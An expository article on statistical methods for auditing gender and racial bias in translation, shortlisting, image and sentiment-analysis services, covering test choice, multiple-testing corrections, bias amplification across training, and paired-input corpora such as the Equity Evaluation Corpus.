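Who should bear the burden of proof depends on what the audit is for. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) separates *certifying* a violation, where a false accusation is the worse error, from *screening* for one, where a missed violation is worse. To certify a violation, an auditor needs the lower end of the interval to exceed the tolerance. In the table above, the translator with 264 "he" would meet that standard, while the one with 232 clearly favours "he" but might still be within tolerance. For screening, the paper offers more sensitive tests that produce more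 false alarms near the boundary. A published rating of BS is closer to an accusation, so it should probably meet the certification standard. A published UCS is a claim of good behaviour and should require an equivalence test.

The 2018 matching rule treats the absence of a significant difference as a match. In blocks of 20 pronouns, an output of 14 "he" and 6 "she" therefore matches both the unbiased 10/10 split (chi-squared 1.7) and the biased 18/2 split (2.5). The same output would get the service rated BS if the input was balanced, and could get it rated UCS if the input was skewed.

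More data doesn't fix this. Suppose a translator turns balanced text into 85% "he". With 40 pronouns, its output matches the 90/10 distribution (0.5), so it is rated BS. With 400, its counts of 340 and 60 differ significantly from 360 and 40 (4.6), so it passes the first step, and if its skewed blocks also come back uneven, it is rated DSBS. As samples grow, an output stops matching any declared distribution that it doesn't reproduce exactly, and nearly every service moves towards DSBS. Declaring a band around the baseline and using an equivalence test in each step would avoid both problems.

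### Three ways to measure the distance

Srivastava and Rossi's system lets the auditor replace the chi-squared test with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test or the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the three methods are not interchangeable when there are only a few categories.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test adds up the shares category by category and takes the largest gap between the two running totals. It was designed for continuous quantities such as height. Arnold and Emerson (2011) explain in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions* that the standard tables make it reject too rarely on discrete data. With 40 pronouns, those tables require a gap above about 0.21, so the test first rejects at 29 uses of "he", whereas the one-sample chi-squared test first rejects at 27.

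Arnold and Emerson also show that the test's result can change when someone reorders the categories, and genders have no natural order. For the output of 14 "he", 14 "she" and 12 others, the largest gap from the baseline is 0.30 in the order "he", "she", other, and the output fails the test. In the order "he", other, "she", the largest gap is 0.15 and the output passes.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the categories, where p is the observed share and q the declared one. It is 0.082 for both a 28–12 split and a 280–120 split because it ignores sample size, so an auditor who uses a fixed cutoff treats strong and weak evidence alike. Multiplying the divergence by twice the sample size gives the G-test statistic. The G-test has nearly the same thresholds as chi-squared and also rejects the declared shares at 27 or more out of 40.

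The divergence is infinite as soon as one "other" appears, because q is zero for that category. If the auditor swaps the two distributions, the "other" category contributes nothing, and an output of 20, 19 and 1 has a divergence of only 0.026. The same output can therefore be infinitely far from the baseline or very close to it, depending on the order of the distributions in the formula.

Tests of the same question can differ in power. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), a method for finding groups for which a model performs poorly, one test had almost no power against moderate differences, while another detected a meaningful share of them. For counts of "he" and "she", the one-sample chi-squared test is a sensible default, and an auditor who uses another test should explain why.

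### Related sentences and random outputs

All the sample sizes above assume that the pronouns are independent. Suppose an auditor sends "She is a nurse" 40 times to a translator that always gives the same answer. The 40 identical results produce a large chi-squared statistic, but they only show how the translator handles one sentence.

Weaker dependence also matters, as in the 2018 texts, which have two sentences each. A translator's choice of pronoun in one sentence may affect its choice in the other. If the two pronouns in a text have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 pronouns carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the auditor should divide the chi-squared statistic by 1.5. An output split 27 to 13 then scores 3.3 instead of 4.9 and no longer counts as biased.

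*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with the same problem at a scale of about two billion data points, where nearly any difference would be statistically significant. It averages each entity's scores across the sentence templates before testing, so the sample size is the number of entities, not the number of queries. An auditor of translators could do the same with occupations.

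A small sample can be more informative when the auditor can match each output to its input. In a round trip through French, the auditor knows which pronoun went into each sentence and can count the changes. Suppose six women come back as men and no men come back as women, leaving 26 men and 14 women. That output passes the one-sample chi-squared test. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, six independent changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time, so the pattern is significant at the 5% level.

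Many language models give different answers to the same input, which adds a second source of chance. In 2026, NIST's *New Report*, on statistical models for AI evaluation, separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. It also distinguished performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all similar questions. A rating is normally a claim about the latter, since customers will translate sentences the auditor never tried.

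To draw conclusions about sentences beyond those tested, new sentences usually help more than repeats. Suppose half the variance in a service's pronouns comes from differences between sentences and half from randomness between attempts. With 200 queries, sending 200 sentences once each gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while sending 20 sentences ten times each gives 8.3 points.

Repeats are still necessary for a claim about a particular sentence, and a few are rarely enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common metrics. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) simulated brand recommendations and estimated the power to detect a large difference at 0.15 to 0.19 with five runs and 0.8 with 15 to 25. These estimates warrant some caution because Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells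 a product based on the protocol, and had to withdraw the run counts recommended in an earlier version after they turned out to rest on synthetic data.

With a deterministic service, the error comes entirely from the choice of inputs, and standard formulas can misestimate it. Huang and Hooker examined car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers, whose systems return the same price for the same profile. They tested whether a rating factor was a proxy for the racial make-up of a zip code. Using the usual formula, they flagged none of the insurers. Using a formula that accounts for deterministic prices, they found a significant effect at all 34, and at 16 of them the effect was large enough to flag.

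### Many tests, one rating

An auditor who tests an unbiased service in eight languages at the 5% level has about a one-in-three chance of flagging at least one language, assuming the tests are independent. With five attributes in each language, there are 40 tests and the chance is 87%. If the overall rating is the worst one in any language, a single false alarm is enough to give the service a BS rating.

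The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For eight languages, this raises the chi-squared threshold from 3.84 to about 7.48, so the one-sample test starts rejecting at 29 occurrences of "he" instead of 27. The correction lowers the test's power in every language.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags rather than the chance of having any. The auditor sorts the p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. The auditor then flags every result up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. Suppose the eight languages have p-values of 0.001, 0.010, 0.018, 0.030, 0.045, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The auditor flags five languages without correction,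 three with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Bonferroni.

Tang and colleagues combine this procedure with their certification test to audit several separate groups at once. The procedure suits a table of ratings by language, where one wrong flag among several does limited harm. An overall rating that depends on the worst language needs the stricter correction.

Under the 2018 matching rule, either correction would backfire in the first step, and more services would be rated BS. A higher threshold makes it harder to find a difference from the biased distributions, so more outputs match them. For example, 28 and 12 would match 36 and 4 under the Bonferroni correction, because the test statistic of 5.0 is below the threshold.

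The same risk arises when an auditor searches for patterns without deciding in advance where to look. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a method that searches for input features associated with a model's errors. In one setting, when the errors were shuffled at random so that any association was false, the search still reported at least one association in 22.6% of trials. Requiring each finding to be confirmed on separate data reduced that to 8.4%. An auditor who notices that a translator does badly on medical occupations should confirm the pattern on new sentences before it affects a rating.

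Comparing the best and worst languages also exaggerates differences. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how often language models refuse certain requests, defines a model's language bias as the gap between its most and least refused languages. With eight languages, the measured gap is almost never zero, even when the languages don't differ. If a translator had the same true share of "he" in all eight languages and an audit counted 40 pronouns in each, the highest and lowest measured shares would differ by about 22 percentage points on average. So a gap of that size in an audit like the 2018 one isn't evidence that the languages differ.

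The rule for combining results across languages matters as much as the tests. A majority rule rates a service BS only if at least five of the eight languages are BS, so independent false alarms almost never decide the rating. But a service with severe bias in only four languages would not be rated BS. Adding up the counts from all languages gives 320 pronouns and much more statistical power, but opposite biases cancel. If a translator returns 30 "he" and 10 "she" through each of four languages and the reverse through the other four, the total is 160 of each.

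Opposite biases cancel in a signed average, so *PowerBench* also reports an unsigned one. Later rating methods from Srivastava's group use a weighted count of rejected tests instead. For a startup that needs only Italian and Hindi, the results for those two languages, each with its sample size and interval, are more useful than any overall rating.

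## What it means to compensate for skewed data or to follow it

A DSBS service is supposed to follow the skew of its data, and a UCS service is supposed to even it out. "Data" here can mean either the test input, which the auditor writes and controls, or the training data, which the auditor never sees. The two-step test varies only the test input. It measures how a translator responds to a text about nine men and one woman, and gives at best indirect evidence about how many men and women appeared in its training data.

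Srivastava and Rossi use both meanings. Their example of an image collection with too few women engineers is about training data, but their ratings describe how a service responds to input. A customer who reads that a UCS service "can even compensate for a possibly biased data set" could easily conclude that the provider has corrected for skewed training data, which the test doesn't show.

A system trained on skewed data can still produce output that isn't skewed. Suppose a translator learned from text in which 90% of the people are men. If both languages have separate words for "he" and "she", it can still translate every "she" correctly, because it only has to copy the gender stated in the sentence. It would then get the same DSBS rating as a translator that learned from balanced text. A system trained on fair data can also be biased because, as Srivastava and Rossi point out, the learning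 algorithm can introduce bias.

Training data matters most when the input leaves something open, such as the nurse's gender in a Turkish sentence. An auditor interested in training should therefore look at ambiguous inputs, where the output shows the service's defaults. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways those defaults can become skewed. Some people are more likely than others to end up in a dataset, and some events are more likely to be reported or easier to detect. But the provider may also have adjusted the defaults after training, so they don't directly show what is in the data.

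### A simple model of the response

A small model makes the ratings easier to interpret. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let *a* be the chance that a "he" in the input comes out as "he", and *b* the chance that a "she" comes out as "he". Assume that the service never drops a pronoun. If a share *p* of the input pronouns are "he", the expected share of "he" in the output is

*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*.

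This is a straight line in *p*. Its slope, *a* − *b*, measures how much of the input's gender the service preserves. A slope of 1 means the service preserves all of it, 0 means it preserves none, and −1 means it reverses the gender. The table gives the output for the three mixes in the 2018 experiment. Any departure from an even split counts as bias.

| Translator | *a* | *b* | "He" out, 10% in | "He" out, 50% in | "He" out, 90% in | Rating |
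|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% | DSBS |
| Swaps every gender | 0 | 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% | DSBS |
| Ignores gender, guesses evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | UCS |
| Changes every second "she" to "he" | 1 | 0.5 | 55% | 75% | 95% | BS |
| Always writes "he" | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | BS |

(Under the 2018 matching rule, the translator that always writes "he" would escape BS, because 40 and 0 differ significantly from 36 and 4.)

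DSBS covers both the best translator in the table and the worst, which gets every person wrong.

To be rated UCS, a service must return an even split both when *p* is 0.5 and when *p* is 0.9. A straight line with the same height at two points is flat, so *a* and *b* must both be 0.5. In practice an auditor allows some tolerance, but if the output may be up to 10 percentage points from even, the slope can be at most 0.25, so the service still removes most of the gender information in its input.

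The argument assumes that *a* and *b* don't depend on the mix. This holds for any service that handles items one at a time, because its output for one text can't depend on how many men and women are in the others. Such a service can get UCS, the top rating, only if its output ignores the input's gender. A translator that does this gets about half the genders wrong, whatever the mix, yet it is rated above a perfect translator, which gets the middle rating.

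Google's UCS rating for Hindi fits this account, since the Hindi text had lost the gender. Whether a translator's guesses split evenly between "he" and "she" depends on the auditor's list of occupations. Suppose a translator always writes "she" for jobs that people associate with women, such as nurse and florist, and "he" for all the rest. If the list has equal numbers of both kinds, and the auditor assigns them to "he" and "she" at random, the output is about half "he" and half "she" whatever the mix in the input. The translator then gets UCS, even though every guess follows a stereotype. If people associate 80% of the listed jobs with men, the same translator gets BS.

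The same averaging can hide stereotypes in real services. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image generators with 75 prompts that named a profession but no gender. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 46.7% of its images overall, which is close to half, but in 96% of the images for stereotypically male professions and 4% of those for stereotypically female ones. Compared with US labour data, it exaggerated the stereotypes more than any other generator in the test. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men in a similar share of its images overall, 48.6%, but in 64% and 37.5% for the two kinds of profession. Contreras works for a company that sells such tests. The percentages for each kind of profession rest on about 25 images, but the difference between 96% and 4% is far too large to be chance.

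### Services that select people

A shortlisting service decides who appears in the output but doesn't change anyone's gender, so *a* and *b* don't apply. The relevant measure is each group's selection rate.

Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the service shortlists 100 people. If it selects 10% of each group, the shortlist has 90 men and 10 women. The same service would return an even shortlist from an even pool, so it gets a DSBS rating. To get a UCS rating, it would have to shortlist 50 men and 50 women, selecting women at nine times the rate of men (50% versus 5.6%).

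An auditor who used the demographic parity gap would reach the opposite verdict. The gap is zero for the DSBS service and 44 percentage points for the UCS service. The men's impact ratio, the measure in New York's hiring law, would be 0.11 for the UCS service.

The UCS service would also have to adjust its selection rates to the makeup of the pool. From 500 men and 500 women it must select both groups at the same rate, and from 100 men and 900 women it must select men at nine times the women's rate. In general, an even shortlist requires the women's rate divided by the men's to equal *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the men's share of the pool. A service that scores each applicant separately against a fixed cutoff can't do this, because its selection rates don't depend on who else applied. It can never be rated UCS, however fair or unfair its scores are. No service can produce an even shortlist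 of more than 200 people from a pool with only 100 women.

### When compensation is desirable

Whether a service should compensate for skewed data depends on what its output is for. A translation or caption describes particular people, so it should above all be accurate. If a translator turns a text about nine women and one man into one about five of each, it gets the gender of at least four people wrong, and the more balanced result doesn't justify those errors.

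The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints that a person was treated worse than others from complaints that she was not treated as she should have been. If a translator renders a woman as a man, she has a complaint of the second kind, and it is no weaker if the translator also renders a man as a woman somewhere else.

At the other extreme, some outputs are estimates of a whole population, and compensating for skewed data is good practice in those cases. Suppose a pollster has answers from 900 men and 100 women and wants to know what a half-female population thinks. The pollster gives each woman's answer nine times the weight of each man's. This is the same factor of nine as in the shortlist, but hardly anyone would call the weighting unfair to men, because nobody gains or loses a job by it.

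Shortlisting is the hard case. The argument for equal treatment is that each applicant should face the same standard. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) makes this precise by separating whether a procedure is fair from whether the resulting distribution is just. It argues that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for each group. For a shortlist, this means that the selected men and the selected women turn out to be suitable at the same rate.

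Suppose a fifth of the applicants in each group are suitable, which is 180 men and 20 women. A shortlist of 90 men and 10 women could consist entirely of suitable people. A shortlist of 50 men and 50 women could include 50 suitable men but at most 20 suitable women, so it is likely to fail the criterion. But the women who applied may be stronger on average, perhaps because weaker candidates were discouraged. If 50 of the 100 women are suitable, an even shortlist can pass, and selecting 10% of each group leaves out at least 40 suitable women. The auditor can't tell which situation applies from the counts of men and women in the pool and on the shortlist.

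The argument for equal outcomes starts from the fact that applicant pools are not neutral. Ntoutsi and colleagues cite a study in which Google's advertising system showed women significantly fewer ads for highly paid jobs than it showed men. If 900 men and 100 women applied because mostly men saw the ad, an employer who treats all the applicants alike still perpetuates the exclusion of women who never saw it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) make the legal case in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, arguing that European Union law aims at substantive equality, meaning equality in people's real situations as well as in the rules applied to them. They recommend "bias transforming" metrics over ones that leave existing inequalities in place.

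This is a good reason not to assume that a skewed pool arose fairly, but a weaker reason to demand an even shortlist from every pool. UCS requires the same correction whether the skew came from a biased ad, unequal access to training or chance in which 1,000 people applied. The law may also prevent such a correction. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a university admissions system that automatically gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 points out of 150, and in 2023 it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Those cases were about race and universities, but an employer whose software favoured women nine to one because few had applied could expect a similar challenge.

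So the ranking of UCS above DSBS above BS doesn't hold for all tasks. The auditor would do better to declare the desired response along with the baseline. The desired response would be a slope of 1 for a translator, equal selection rates among comparable applicants for most shortlisting services, and the population's own shares for a population estimate.

### Telling compensation from indifference

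The two-step test records only totals, which can't distinguish a service that evens out a skew from one that is unaffected by it. A table comparing each item's input with its output can tell them apart. For example, two translators might both return 20 "he" and 20 "she" from every block, one by guessing at random and the other by tracking the totals and changing just enough pronouns to balance them.

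| Input ("he", "she") | Changes by the guesser | Changes by the balancer |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 10 "he" to "she", 10 "she" to "he" | none |
| 36, 4 | 18 "he" to "she", 2 "she" to "he" | 16 "he" to "she" |
| 4, 36 | 2 "he" to "she", 18 "she" to "he" | 16 "she" to "he" |

Both the balancer and the guesser get a UCS rating, but only the balancer compensates for skewed data. It leaves balanced text alone, and in skewed text it changes only the majority pronoun. The guesser makes about 20 changes in every block, in both directions.

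If a service handles items one at a time, the item-level table makes the second step of the test unnecessary. A single balanced block is enough to estimate both *a* and *b*, and the formula then predicts the output for any mix. Balanced text also gives the best estimates, because a 90/10 block has only four examples of the rarer pronoun. With 20 examples of each pronoun, as in 2018, an estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 100 examples of each.

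An auditor who suspects that a service responds to the mix should send more than the three mixes used in 2018. Five blocks with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% "he" should give outputs close to a straight line if *a* and *b* are constant. A summariser that calls everyone "he" when most people in the text are men, and "she" when most are women, would instead return 0%, 0%, 100% and 100% from the four skewed blocks. The two-step test would rate it DSBS if ties came out evenly, even though it exaggerates the skew where a faithful summariser would copy it. A service that handles items one at a time can't exaggerate the skew in this way. If its output is even on balanced text, its output on skewed text can be at most as skewed as the input.

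When the input leaves gender open, it gives the model no gender ratio to follow, so the auditor needs an outside baseline. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten language models to write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Every model wrote about fewer men than the US workforce would suggest, by 14 to 29 percentage points on average, which on its own would suggest compensation for a history of stories about men. However, the ranking of occupations from most male to most female still resembled the one in labour statistics, and in all ten models it was even closer to a ranking based on people's stereotypes.

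These models seem to have inherited the order of the occupations and then shifted the overall level towards women. A service can therefore follow skewed data and compensate for it at the same time, and a single rating across all occupations would capture only the shift.

### What the training data shows

Researchers who have a model's training data can check directly for *bias amplification*, which occurs when the model's output is more skewed than the data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for learners of English, defines it as the disparity between groups in the model's predictions minus the disparity in the data. A positive value means that the model amplifies the disparity, a value near zero that it preserves it, and a negative value that it weakens or reverses it. These categories resemble BS, DSBS and UCS, but they describe how the model responds to its training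 data, which the two-step test can't measure.

The idea goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017). They trained a model to recognise what people in photographs were doing and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions for new images. For each activity, they took the gender with the larger share in training and measured how much that share grew in the predictions. It grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and by 7.2 points for activities that were at least 70% one gender in training. For a second model, which recognised objects, the average was 3.6 points.

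In the model with *a* and *b*, this could happen, for example, if the system recognises half of the male cooks and, whenever it is unsure, answers "woman" because most cooks in training were women. Then *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, and 33% men in the images becomes 16.5% in the output, very close to the real figure. Given an even mix of cooks, the same system would report 25% men and be rated BS. The two-step test can therefore provide indirect evidence about training, because a skew in the training data shows up as BS when the input is so hard to read that the service resorts to its default answer.

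Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the predictions, which cut the amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects with almost no loss of accuracy. They aimed to match the ratio in the training data, so a perfect correction would have left cooking at 33% men. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, notes that amplification measures bias without depending on parity, so a model that reproduces the ratios in a very unequal dataset scores zero.

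Even auditors who have the training data can easily compare the wrong things. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared images from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with its training images for 62 occupations. At first, the generated images seemed to be 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split. But the prompts didn't mention gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did, and captions mentioned it more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. For example, they mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that resembled the prompts and left gender out, the difference fell to 4.35 points, so most of the apparent amplification came from the mismatch between captions and prompts.

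It is harder to tell whether a language model compensates for skewed data or follows it, because developers train the model in stages. They first pretrain it on a huge collection of text, then post-train it on example answers and on people's or other models' preferences. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) traced 220 occupations through OLMo, a model whose developers published its training data. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in the pretraining text. Across occupations, the average distance from an even split was 25 percentage points in that text and 35 in the pretrained model's output, so the model amplified the skew. The distance fell to 21 points after training on example answers and returned to 25 after preference training, but this last version over-represented women in most occupations. An auditor who saw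 only the final model would probably have guessed the wrong direction for the skew in the pretraining text.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3 when they asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. Training on example answers multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31, and after two more stages the odds were 3.14 times those of the pretrained model. If the pretrained model had written about women half the time, that would bring their share to about 76%. The example answers don't explain the change, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

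Some of the first jump may come from the wording of the prompts, since the pretrained model can only continue a text and both studies had to prompt it differently from the later versions. Gadhia and colleagues also tested only one small model. Still, their result is a strong reason not to infer a model's training data from its outputs, because even people who had the data couldn't find the source of the skew in it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) gives another example, which is that language models prefer text written by language models. This preference is unlikely to come from their training data. The paper concludes that cleaner data would help but probably wouldn't be enough.

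Design choices can also change the skew. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, used a mathematical analysis of simplified models to compare one model shared by two groups with a separate model for each. The shared model can have a larger difference in error between the groups than the separate models do, even when both supply the same amount of data. The size of the effect depends on the number of parameters, how strongly the developer penalises complexity and when training stops. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports an experiment with image generators trained on photographs in which 58% of the people were female. A shallow generator roughly matched that share, while deeper ones exaggerated it.

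*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that the settings used to generate images with a trained model can raise or lower its bias without retraining. A provider could therefore change a service's rating without changing the model or its training data.

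## Experiments that change only the protected attribute

A paired-input test requires neither the training data nor a baseline distribution, since the two outputs only have to match each other. Sentiment scorers estimate how positive a text is, or how much of an emotion such as anger it expresses. They suit this test because their outputs are numbers, so the auditor can subtract one from the other. A customer-support department might use a sentiment scorer to decide which complaints to answer first, and a biased one could put an angry man ahead of an equally angry woman.

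### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) presents the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 English test sentences. The sentences come from eleven templates, each with a slot for a person. The slot takes either one of 20 phrases, which form ten pairs such as "my daughter" and "my son", or one of 40 first names that Americans associate with African American or European American women or men. Seven templates also have a slot for one of 20 emotion words, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking." The other four are neutral, such as "I saw Ebony in the market."

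"Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems" tested 219 entries that 50 teams had submitted to a competition on scoring tweets. Each entry predicted one quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or the overall positivity of the text. The teams also had to run their systems on a second test set "of unknown origin" and learned its purpose only after the competition, so they couldn't adjust their outputs to it. A provider could do that now because the test set is public.

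For gender, each entry produced 1,584 pairs of scores. For race, Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the scores separately over the 20 African American names and the 20 European American names, which gave 144 pairs. They used a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within pairs is further from zero than chance would explain. Because they ran 438 tests, they applied the Bonferroni correction and required a p-value below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

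The table shows how many entries scored one group significantly higher.

| Predicted quantity | Entries | Women higher | Men higher | African American names higher | European American names higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Positivity | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

167 entries (76%) differed by gender and 186 (85%) by race. The pattern was clearer for race, with most systems predicting more anger, fear and sadness when the sentence had an African American name and more joy when it had a European American one.

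The differences were mostly small. Among entries with a significant gender difference, the average gap was at most 0.03, although the largest gap for a single pair was 0.34. Whether 0.03 matters depends on how the customer uses the score. If a company escalates every message with an anger score above 0.70, a shift of 0.03 affects only messages that would otherwise have scored just below it. If the company instead ranks thousands of messages with nearly equal scores, the same shift could move many people up or down the queue.

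A significant result here means that a system's scores differed consistently in one direction, which doesn't measure how sensitive the system is to gender. On anger, the 12 entries with no significant difference had larger gaps than the 21 that scored women's sentences significantly higher. When the 12 scored the woman's sentence higher, the gap averaged 0.042, and when they scored it lower, it averaged 0.043. For the 21, the averages were 0.019 and 0.014. The larger gaps weren't significant because they went in both directions and cancelled out, so an auditor should report an unsigned average here too.

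Most of the entries that passed also did poorly on ordinary tweets. Of the 25 entries that ranked in the top five for their task, five (20%) showed no significant gender difference, compared with 24% of all entries. For gender, these figures give little support to Kiritchenko and Mohammad's inference that bias is even more common among accurate systems.

The number of sentences also affected the results. On the neutral templates alone, with 44 pairs per entry, 190 of the 219 entries showed no significant gender difference. The gaps tended to be larger than in the full corpus, so the better result was mainly due to low statistical power.

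Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested their own simple system, trained only on the competition's training tweets. Its predictions differed slightly by gender and very slightly by race, and the racial differences went in the opposite direction from those of most entries. For example, it predicted more anger for European American names. This suggests that many teams introduced the more familiar stereotypes through other resources, such as word representations learned from large collections of text, or through their learning methods, though the experiment can't separate these causes.

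A first name is an imperfect way to change only race. It can also suggest a person's age, class or place of birth, so different results for "Latoya" and "Katie" may partly reflect one of those. Averaging over 20 names reduces the effect of any single name, but not the effect of an association that most names on one list share. The same problem affects name-swap audits of language models.

### Four more languages

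*Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to Japanese, simplified Chinese, German and Spanish. Translating the English templates word for word would have produced ungrammatical or unnatural sentences. In German, for instance, the word for the person changes form with its role in the sentence. The researchers worked with native speakers to adapt the templates, then checked 200 examples per language twice by hand.

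For gender, they swapped pairs of words such as "him" and "her". For race and migration in German and Japanese, they usually compared a named group with a word that doesn't specify a group, for example "the Turk" with "him". They avoided "white person" as the comparison because people rarely write it, and the odd phrasing might affect a model's output. In Spanish they used first names, and in Chinese they tested only gender because they lacked suitable material. Each language's set, including the English one used for comparison, contains between 2,880 and 4,928 gender pairs.

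The models rated each sentence from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The bias measure is the average of the privileged group's score minus the other group's score, so a positive value means the model rated sentences about women or minorities more negatively. Suppose that in 100 pairs, three sentences drop from 5 to 1 when the person changes from a man to a woman. The average is 3 × 4/100, or 0.12. Twelve sentences that each drop by one point would give the same average, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also counted how often each score changed into each other score.

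They trained every model on Amazon reviews, with equal numbers of each rating. The baseline was a simple classifier that uses only which words a review contains. They compared it with BERT, a language model pretrained on text in the relevant language, and with a smaller version of BERT where available.

The baseline was the most biased model in every language for both gender and race, though its gender bias was often against men. English models tended to be less biased than those in the other four languages. When a German sentence was changed to refer to the minority instead of the privileged group, the baseline often went from very positive to very negative, whereas BERT more often went from neutral to negative and sometimes erred in the other direction.

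Pretraining seems to make a sentiment scorer less biased, but some of the benefit may come from better accuracy. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the baselines scored 0.38 to 0.53, while the full-size BERT models scored 0.56 to 0.65. When a model often misreads reviews, its ratings can more easily change for irrelevant reasons. The five-point scale could add to this, since a tiny change inside the model can be enough to change a sentence's rating.

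*Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) used the same test sets to compare single-language models with models that apply what they learned in one language to another, and found that this transfer can increase bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn against treating a result that shows no bias as proof of safety, because the test can only find biases that its sentences cover.

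### When gender comes with other differences

Texts from real use rarely come in matched pairs. Suppose the women who write to a company mostly complain about late refunds, while the men mostly ask about opening hours. A sentiment scorer will give the women's messages lower scores even if gender has no effect on its scoring. The auditor has to separate any effect of gender from the effect of the messages' content.

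Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta (2023), in *Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2024, proposed a rating method for this problem. It starts from a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph has three variables:

- *X*, the emotion word in the sentence
- *Z*, the protected attribute, which is gender or gender and race
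- *Y*, the sentiment score

The arrow from the emotion word (*X*) to the score (*Y*) should exist, because a sentiment scorer ought to respond to "happy" and "grim". An arrow from gender (*Z*) to *Y* would be bias. Whether there is an arrow from *Z* to *X* depends on the test data. There is one if, for example, the sentences about women contain more negative words. If gender also affects the score, it is a *confounder*, and the route from *X* back to *Z* and on to *Y* is called a *backdoor path*, which distorts the apparent effect of the word on the score.

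The researchers built four groups of test data from the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

| Group | Protected attribute | Are emotion words linked to it? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gender | No | Weighted rejection score |
| 2 | Gender | Yes | Deconfounding impact estimate |
| 3 | Gender and race | No | Weighted rejection score |
| 4 | Gender and race | Yes | Deconfounding impact estimate |

The experiments covered five systems. TextBlob uses a fixed list of scored words, while DistilBERT and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) are neural networks. The other two were reference points, one giving random scores and the other deliberately biased.

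### The weighted rejection score

The *weighted rejection score* (WRS) measures how often the average output differs between groups. For each pair of groups, such as men and women, the auditor runs a t-test at three confidence levels. In the preprint, rejecting the hypothesis of equal averages adds 1 to the score at 95%, 0.8 at 70%, and 0.6 at 60%. A difference significant at one level is also significant at the lower levels, so each comparison scores 0, 0.6, 1.4 or 2.4.

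Suppose a service scores 100 sentences about men and 100 about women on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score is 0.17 for men and 0.10 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. The standard error of the difference is 0.4 × √(2/100), or about 0.057, so the t statistic is 0.07/0.057, or about 1.2. For samples of this size, the thresholds are about 1.97 for 95%, 1.04 for 70% and 0.84 for 60%. The t statistic exceeds the 70% and 60% thresholds, so the WRS is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

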